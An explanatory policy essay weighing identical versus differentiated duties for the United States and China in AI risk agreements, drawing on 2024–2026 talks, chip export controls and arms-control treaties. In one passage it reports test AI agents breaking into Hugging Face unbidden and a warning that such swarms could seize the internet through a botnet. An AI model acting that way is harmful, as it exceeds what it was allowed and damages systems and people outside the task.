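# Equal or differentiated obligations for the United States and China in AI risk agreements

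## The US–China talks on AI risk and three meanings of equal obligation

Most of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in the United States and China. Since 2024 the two governments have held official talks about the dangers of AI, such as agents that break into computer networks without being told to, or weapons that fire without a human decision. The talks have produced statements and a promised hotline, but no treaty. If the two governments negotiated an agreement on AI risk, they would have to decide whether both countries should have the same duties.

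Symmetric obligations are worded identically for every party, while differentiated responsibilities vary between parties in content, strictness or timing. An agreement could require the United States and China to begin pre-release testing of powerful models on the same date, or require the United States to begin two years earlier because its companies are ahead. It could also let each state write its own pledge and announce it within a shared framework. Whether a design treats the two states equally depends on which of at least three meanings of "equal" applies.

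### Equal in form, in burden, in result

An obligation is equal in form when the same text applies to everyone. A swimming pool that charges each visitor five euros treats them equally in this sense, whatever they earn. Equality of burden means that the obligation is equally heavy for everyone relative to what they have. Finland sets fines for serious speeding in days of income, so a surgeon and a cleaner who drive equally fast pay very different sums but lose roughly the same number of days' earnings. Equality of result means that everyone ends up in the same position. A parent who shares out sweets so that both children end up with six gives more to the child who started with fewer.

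An AI rule can easily be equal in one of these senses and unequal in another. One example is a ban on training any model with more than a fixed amount of compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators use it as a proxy for capability because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A high limit would affect only frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day.

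Suppose both states set the ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP. A US company has a training run of twice that size ready to start, and the largest run any Chinese company plans is a fifth of the ceiling. The text is the same for both states, but the burden is unequal because only the US company has to cancel a run. The result could still be equal on this one measure, since the Chinese company can grow its runs fivefold and draw level with the US company at the ceiling. A US negotiator could therefore call the ban unfair and a Chinese negotiator could call it fair without either misreading it. A duty with a large fixed cost, such as running a testing laboratory, could instead be a heavier burden on the Chinese company.

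Drafters who differentiate duties give up equality of form, usually hoping to come closer to equality of burden or result, though they may not succeed. They can also differentiate duties to preserve an advantage that one state already holds.

The official language of the current talks does not make clear which meaning the two governments intend. After the leaders' summit of May 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". By September the wording had become "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* attributed the same words to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Reciprocity sounds like equality of form, since each side does what the other does, but fairness could mean any of the three.

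### The official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

US and Chinese government delegations met to discuss AI for the first time in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. In their separate readouts, the US side said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side said it had objected to US restrictions on China's AI sector. So the talks covered the dispute over access to technology, as well as AI risk, from the first meeting.

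In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported the commitment. It is a clear example of a symmetric obligation, since a single sentence applies equally to both countries and does not mention which has more warheads or better AI models. The commitment included no way to check whether either country was complying.

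The next step came eighteen months later, when Donald Trump, by then US president, visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed this on 19 May and, in the English of Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), called the countries "two leading AI powers". In CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the phrase was "two major AI powers". The difference may only reflect a translator's choice, but it would matter if an agreement ever placed heavier duties on leading powers. Guo put both countries in the same category in either version, while the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ranked them. After talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, Bessent spoke of "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers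 in the world", according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). He also said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security.

That proposal became the main AI outcome of Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the same two commitments,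 as did China's State Council, whose text ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed beside the American one. The American and State Council texts match almost word for word, except that the Chinese version has "AI" instead of "SI" and "in November" instead of "by November".

The two sides gave different accounts even of what to call the subject. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry, in a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The leaders also described the purpose of the talks differently. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026),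 Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. His remarks, as reported there, did not endorse Trump's account of China's position.

The channel is so far only an outline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which kinds of incident would trigger it or what the notices would contain. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. A channel of this kind would formally place the same obligation on both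 countries, but whichever country runs more advanced agents would presumably have more to report.

Bessent gave the fullest US description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. He listed only exchanges, and proposed no limit on what either side may build and no duty for only one side.

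Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The two governments' accounts of what they settled on military AI are not the same:

| | What the official account contains |
|---|---|
| United States (Bessent, on CNBC, 20 November) | Both presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions |
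| China (Xinhua's report of Xi's remarks) | Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

In the US version, which Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described an agreement about military operations. In the Chinese version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relayed from Xinhua, Xi put a general aim to Trump, with no mention of the military. The two accounts are compatible, but this exchange lacks Chinese confirmation of the narrower pledge, whereas both governments reported the nuclear sentence of 2024. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice.

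It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Experts who spoke to VOA expected it around or during the APEC summit, and Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. The reports from Shenzhen describe a conversation between the two presidents but mention no session of officials on AI, no named delegates and no exchange of testing methods. The two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met without publicity.

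Trump and Xi next expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. Reuters reported that tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce were left for that meeting. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Neither report mentions an AI item on the Miami agenda.

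### Where the two sides start

How heavily a given duty would burden each country depends on how far apart their AI capabilities are, which is usually measured in months. Analysts take the score of the follower's best model today and work out how long ago the leader's best model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the best open-weight models lag the best models of any kind by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

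Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have built their international position largely on open-weight models, while the leading US companies mostly keep the parameters of their best models private. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models is therefore often used as a rough proxy for comparing China with the United States, although Chinese companies also have closed models and US companies also publish open ones. The reliance on open weights also matters for an agreement because a developer cannot recall a model that others have already copied.

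Neither estimate covers unreleased models or measures how many copies of a model each country has the chips to run, which may matter as much as the quality of a single copy. If progress speeds up, the same four-month lag will also span a larger difference in ability. The figures do support the more modest judgement of Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official whose remarks VOA reported, that the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

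The gap seems to be much larger in chips than in models, where it is a matter of months. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, though he is an interested party and gave no measure. The United States aims to preserve this gap through export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related services to China. The most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers may purchase is the H200, from the company's second tier, and the seller needs a licence. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them.

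Until November 2026 the controls applied mainly to the physical chip. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to ship advanced AI processors to some 40 countries, or to any country if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another restricted country. A Chinese company could still rent time on the same processors in, say, a Malaysian data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers the controls, targeted this practice with an interim final rule that most accounts date to 16 November. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries.

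The new licence requirement applies to advanced chips bound for any data centre worldwide that gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of about 750. A cluster of that size, running for 90 days at 40 per cent of its peak speed, would perform around 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. On this arithmetic,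 Chinese companies can still rent enough capacity for smaller projects without triggering the rule, but not enough to train a frontier model at one site in a few months.

Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work between linked data centres, and the rule also covers chips they had already installed, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also added a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts companies headquartered in the US if they file monthly reports.

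So the United States already imposes duties that depend on a company's nationality, outside any agreement with China. Given what the Chinese delegation said in Geneva, Chinese negotiators would probably count these controls when they judge whether a new set of identical duties is equal. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, which is unlikely to have softened that view. The rule's legal basis is less certain than its scope. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export regulations, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explained, and the bureau had asked Congress for a statute to cover remote access. Public comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027.

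## The case for identical obligations

The main argument for identical obligations is that the danger from an AI system depends on what it can do and how well its developer controls it, so the same rule should apply wherever the developer is. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, thought every company should act as if it had happened to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) estimated that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Such a swarm would do the same damage if a Chinese company had built it.

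The two countries' systems may not be equally dangerous today. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) says the Chinese Communist Party probably worries less about China's own developers than about a US company rushing out a new model under competitive pressure. A supporter of identical duties can accept that US companies pose the greater danger for now. If an agreement requires a safety test for any model that can break into computer networks, each company has to run the test once its own model reaches that ability. US companies would therefore have to comply first for as long as they lead, even if the agreement doesn't name them.

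There is also a legal argument. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It bases this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when the harm could be irreversible. If this is right, Washington and Beijing both have a duty to act. That duty may not be the same for both, because under the best-known statement of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, states should apply it "according to their capabilities".

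### Status, verification and politics at home

If the obligations are identical, neither government has to sign a document that ranks it below the other. This probably matters in Beijing. In late August 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as China's conditions for the September talks. It said the United States "must first prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies", in a translation quoted by the Center for American Progress. A text that exempted US companies would clearly fail this condition, although a state media post is not a negotiating position and equal effectiveness requires more than equal wording.

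Identical duties are also easier to check. Suppose an agreement capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States and 10²⁷ FLOP in China. A US company could arrange for a Chinese partner to do its largest run, so inspectors would have to establish who was behind each run as well as its size. With a single ceiling, they would only need to establish the size. Each government would also hesitate to demand inspections that it would not accept in its own laboratories.

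The history of US–Soviet arms control suggests that equal numbers are easier to defend in Washington, too. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement in 1972 that froze missile launchers at roughly the numbers each side had built or begun. This left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States with 1,054. The Nixon administration defended the gap by pointing out that the United States had more bombers and could put more warheads on each missile. Congress nevertheless passed an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson that urged the president not to accept lower limits than the Soviet Union's in any future treaty. SALT II, signed in 1979, set the same overall ceiling for both countries, although the Senate never voted on it.

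A US president could present identical AI duties as relief for American companies. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration runs an unpublished, de facto licensing system for frontier models that exempts Chinese open-weight models. The administration used export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of another model. An agreement with one standard would at least put Chinese competitors under the same kind of rule. It would also fit the September summit's language of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity," at least on reciprocity.

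### Arms-control treaties with equal duties

Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, compares frontier AI safety with the Cold War limits on chemical and biological weapons, which adversaries accepted because they feared the same outcomes. Each weapons treaty imposes the same prohibitions on every party, but only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids all parties to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. China joined in 1984 on the same terms as the United States. The Soviet Union had signed at the start and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, as Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added on-site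 visits. The equal wording prevented disputes about status but gave parties no way to detect cheating.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons on the same terms for every party and requires each to admit inspectors. Within 30 days of joining, each party must declare any chemical weapons it holds and any sites where it used to make them, and must then destroy them. It must also declare civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities. No state may hold more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous group, which includes sarin and mustard gas, for research, medical or protective purposes. For phosgene, which the plastics industry uses in bulk, a government must declare any plant site that makes more than 30 tonnes a year and admit inspectors to sites that make more than 200. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)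 carries out these routine inspections. Any party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another country, though none has done so.

China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on the day it opened, 13 January 1993, and deposited its ratification on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States. It declared former production facilities, and the Chinese government counts several hundred visits by OPCW inspectors since then. China has the largest chemical industry in the world, so it receives more routine inspections than most parties under the same rules. It also benefits from a clause that requires every party to destroy chemical weapons it abandoned on another party's territory. In practice this mostly binds Japan, whose army left large numbers of chemical shells in China in 1945.

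Both countries' records are open to dispute. The US State Department has said in recent years that it cannot certify China's compliance, citing research on drugs and toxins that could have military uses. The United States passed a law in 1998 that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. A state can therefore sign the same text as others and still weaken its obligations through domestic law.

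It is less clear whether Beijing has ever explicitly called the convention "non-discriminatory." Its ratification and the inspections show that it could accept the terms, but they are weaker evidence that it considers them fair. China did complain of discrimination by the Australia Group, an informal group of mostly Western states that coordinates export controls on chemicals and equipment outside the treaty. In the 1990s Chinese officials argued that parties to the convention should not impose such controls on one another. China could make the same complaint about an AI agreement that left chip controls in place.

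New START, the US–Russian treaty that ran from 2011 to 2026, is a closer parallel to a limit on training compute, because it capped quantities instead of banning a weapon. Both countries had the same three ceilings, but they started from different positions:

| | Ceiling for each country | United States, February 2011 | Russia, February 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed nuclear warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
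| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 |
| All launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 865 |

The United States had to make cuts to meet all three of New START's ceilings, while Russia was already below two of them. Some Republican senators objected to this, but the Senate still approved the treaty. Each side could choose its own mix of weapons under the ceilings. The two sides exchanged data twice a year, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Verification broke down before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

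New START shows that a country that leads on some measure can accept an equal ceiling that requires it to give up more than the other side. The treaty is weaker evidence about China, which never joined and whose arsenal was so much smaller that a ceiling of 1,550 warheads would have restrained only the United States and Russia.

Werbach raises a difficulty with all these precedents. Many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unpatched software flaws, are also useful to armies and intelligence services, and he doubts that either country will give up its own ability to do this. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 partly because its military saw little use for them. By that logic, an identical ban has the best prospects when it covers something neither military wants, such as an agent that ignores its operators, and much weaker prospects for an agent that attacks networks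 on command.

### AI proposals that would bind both countries

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of such systems, perhaps for decades. Its rules on training runs resemble the tiers of the chemical treaty:

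| Size of training run | Rule for every party |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with the coalition's approval and under monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The upper limit on training compute is low enough that both countries would have to forbid new runs as large as ones their companies have already completed, although people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ to train gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model.

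To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. At 40 per cent of peak 16-bit speed, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴. The current US export rule, from November 2026, sets a threshold of about 760 H100s for data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries, whereas the draft's limit of 16 is the same for every owner.

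The parties would also restrict research on AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. If coalition members found a country working towards superintelligence, they would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting its work.

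These duties are symmetric between the United States and China, but less so for other states. The two countries would be the first members of the executive council that governs the agreement, while other states would join without a guaranteed seat. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead. They say that neither government is worried enough to sign yet, and propose reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency measures.

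More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The Center for American Progress reports that the signatories asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", by which they meant AI that does the work of building its successors. They didn't define a mechanism, so the letter has no thresholds or enforcement, and the international efforts it calls for could involve either identical or unequal duties.

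Amodei's September essay goes further and proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, coordination with China has four levels, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei models this limit on SALT.

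A shared speed limit would be hard to enforce. As The New Indian Express points out, satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering routine questions. Amodei acknowledges this verification problem and proposes embedded evaluators to solve it. A symmetric agreement with inspections would require Beijing to decide whether to admit such evaluators to DeepSeek, and Washington to decide whether to let Chinese ones into Anthropic.

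The Center for American Progress asked for less, since it wanted something the two governments could achieve at their September meetings. It proposed five outcomes:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of the "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on controlling AI
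- a statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control

None of these includes a training limit or a penalty, and all would apply equally to both countries. On research, the think tank suggests that US companies might be wise to publish some of their safety methods even if China did not reciprocate, because safer Chinese models would benefit everyone. The September summit produced a communication channel and a date for further talks, which correspond to the first item and part of the third.

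### A shared pace with continued chip controls

Amodei wants the United States to slow down without losing its lead. On China, he supports restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a more capable one), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

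Combining an equal speed limit with chip controls could make the rule quite unequal in practice. Suppose each country may double the size of its largest training run every year, and the US starts with a run ten times as large as China's. If both grow as fast as the agreement allows, the ratio is still ten to one after three years. If a chip shortage holds Chinese growth to 50 per cent a year, the ratio rises to about 24 to one. The package would be unequal even though the speed limit is equal in form, because the chip controls restrict Chinese buyers and have no American counterpart. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development.

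Amodei and his allies could reply that chip controls are separate from the agreement. Western states restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the SALT years, and the two superpowers still agreed on equal ceilings. In an August 2026 post, CCTV asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". On this view, the agreement would address the security threat, while chip controls would be part of the competition.

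They would add that the United States can slow down only because it has a lead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend that lead to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations. The controls would also protect against violations, since a country with few advanced chips cannot sprint ahead if it breaks the agreement. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

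These are serious reasons for keeping the controls, but they do not make the package symmetric. The Soviet Union could build missiles up to the SALT ceilings without Western technology, whereas Chinese companies need advanced chips to reach a ceiling on training. An explicit premise of the leverage argument is that one side should stay ahead. Amodei assumed the same in an earlier essay on DeepSeek, where he wrote that export controls serve to keep "democratic nations at the forefront of AI development". Readers who share that aim may find the package wise, but the argument for it supports differentiated treatment.

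Unequal obligations may also make agreement harder. The New Indian Express describes researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modeling a race between a leader and a laggard. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. Making the laggard more afraid of a catastrophe prevents this in the model, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. The model is simplified, and the argument for unequal terms as insurance still holds if China would cheat anyway. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. If so, the United States needs China's consent more than Amodei's terms suggest.

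The MIRI draft offers a way to fit export controls into an equal agreement. Scher and colleagues direct the controls mainly at states that stay outside the agreement, and rely on monitoring to stop misuse within it. Under this approach, China could gain access to more chips by placing them in monitored facilities, under rules that also applied to American owners. Amodei's promise to maintain export controls appears to rule out that exchange.

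## The two classes of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

A two-class treaty divides its parties into two named groups with different rights and duties. The best known is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Five of its parties may keep nuclear weapons, and all the others promise not to acquire them. China is one of the five, so its history with the NPT is some of the best evidence of how Beijing behaves when an unequal agreement favours it.

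### The duties of each class

Article IX separates the classes by a date. A nuclear-weapon state is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all done. Russia later took the Soviet Union's place. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, however advanced its laboratories. The treaty text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a page of the UN's disarmament office, gives the two classes these main duties:

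| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | May not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them | May not make, receive or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | No duty to accept inspections | Must accept inspections of all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| IV | Right to peaceful nuclear energy | Same right |
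| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Same duty |

Article I does not stop the five from keeping their weapons or building more. Under Article III, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories to weapons. The five have each voluntarily opened some civil plants to the agency, but they choose which ones. Article III also requires that states in both classes supply nuclear material, or the equipment for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the material comes under inspection.

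Articles IV and VI formally apply to all parties equally. Under Article IV, all parties have the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and those able to help others do so are expected to, especially in developing countries. Article VI commits all parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament but sets no deadline. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, but they have not done so in the thirty years since.

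A state cannot move into the nuclear-weapon class unless the treaty is amended, and each nuclear-weapon state can veto amendments. Without an amendment, a country that first tested a bomb after 1966 can join only by giving up its weapons. Countries without weapons still benefit from accepting this arrangement. Sweden, for example, had studied how to build a bomb, and by giving up that option it gained some assurance that its non-nuclear neighbours would do the same.

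### How China came to join

In 1968 the People's Republic of China had no seat at the United Nations and had taken no part in drafting the NPT. That June Peking Review (1968), China's official English-language weekly, ran a commentary under a headline calling the treaty a "nuclear fraud" by the United States and the Soviet Union. The same issue welcomed Julius Nyerere on a state visit as president of Tanzania, which had just voted against the treaty in the UN General Assembly along with Albania, Cuba and Zambia. Another 21 states abstained, according to the IAEA, and 18 of those were in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

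Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, describes China's policy in those years as resistance to a US–Soviet nuclear monopoly, on the side of the Third World. But unlike the Third World countries it sided with, China had tested a bomb in October 1964, so it was already one of the five privileged states under the treaty it denounced.

China joined on 9 March 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state. Zhan connects the change to China's rising status after the Cold War, when arms control became a way of dealing with other major powers. In the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016), Sha, who in practice led the Chinese delegation at the treaty's 1995 renewal, recalled that China had lived under Western sanctions for decades and had seen no reason to join agreements that others had written without it. That changed when Deng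 Xiaoping opened China to the world. Even so, Sha said, many people in the 1990s believed that the NPT was discriminatory, and Beijing saw a "small imbalance" in favour of the states with nuclear weapons.

The treaty's original term was 25 years, and in 1995 the parties had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for another fixed term. Sha had worked with American diplomats for an indefinite extension. By his account, he learned just before the conference that his own government had settled on 25 years, and he persuaded it in New York to change its position. He told his colleagues that more than 90 of the 178 parties had already sponsored the indefinite option, including many poor countries with close ties to Beijing. He also argued that a fixed term might encourage some states to use the time to prepare a bomb.

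This is one man's recollection, 21 years later, of an argument he won, and he misdates China's accession by a year. But China's hesitation was visible at the time. *Keeping the Nuclear Genie in the Bottle*, a Los Angeles Times editorial from April 1995, mentioned "uncertain signals" from Beijing. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely. In exchange, the Non-Aligned Movement, the main group of developing countries, secured promises that included a test-ban treaty and further steps towards disarmament.

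Sha remembered China as "sandwiched" between the other nuclear powers and the developing countries, which tended to see all five nuclear powers as "bad guys". His account suggests that Chinese officials can sign a treaty they consider discriminatory if it places China in the favored class and enough developing countries support it.

Today Beijing defends the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, at least as a temporary arrangement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), submitted to this year's review of the treaty, calls the NPT a "cornerstone" and asks states that remain outside to join without nuclear weapons. It also asks the five nuclear-weapon states to promise not to seek permanent possession of their weapons. China puts the main duty to disarm on the countries with the two largest arsenals, and uses this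 to justify staying out of three-way talks with Washington and Moscow. The ministry's national report still explains the Chinese bomb as a way to "break the nuclear monopoly".

In the working paper, China opposes any country using non-proliferation "as an excuse" for export controls that cut supply chains. The passage concerns nuclear technology, but Chinese officials could make the same argument about AI chips in much the same words.

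### What the treaty achieved

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Besides the five that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, they are India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. That is far fewer than experts once feared. After India's first test in 1974, the US Central Intelligence Agency thought that ten more countries had the potential and the incentives to follow, according to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

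The treaty's membership grew slowly, from 97 parties at the end of 1975 to 141 at the end of 1990, according to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020). Almost every state now belongs.

It is hard to say how much of this the NPT caused. Bunk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence and gives much of the credit to factors outside the treaty. The United States promised to defend allies that gave up the bomb, the Soviet Union held back its own allies, and after 1974 nuclear exporters agreed on common controls. An AI treaty that copied only the two classes would therefore leave out part of what seems to have worked.

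The parties review the treaty about every five years, and they last agreed on a final document in 2010. At the 2015 conference the United States blocked consensus over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to passages on its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without a document, chiefly because of a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the US delegation insisted on the sentence. Iran refused it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the US and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

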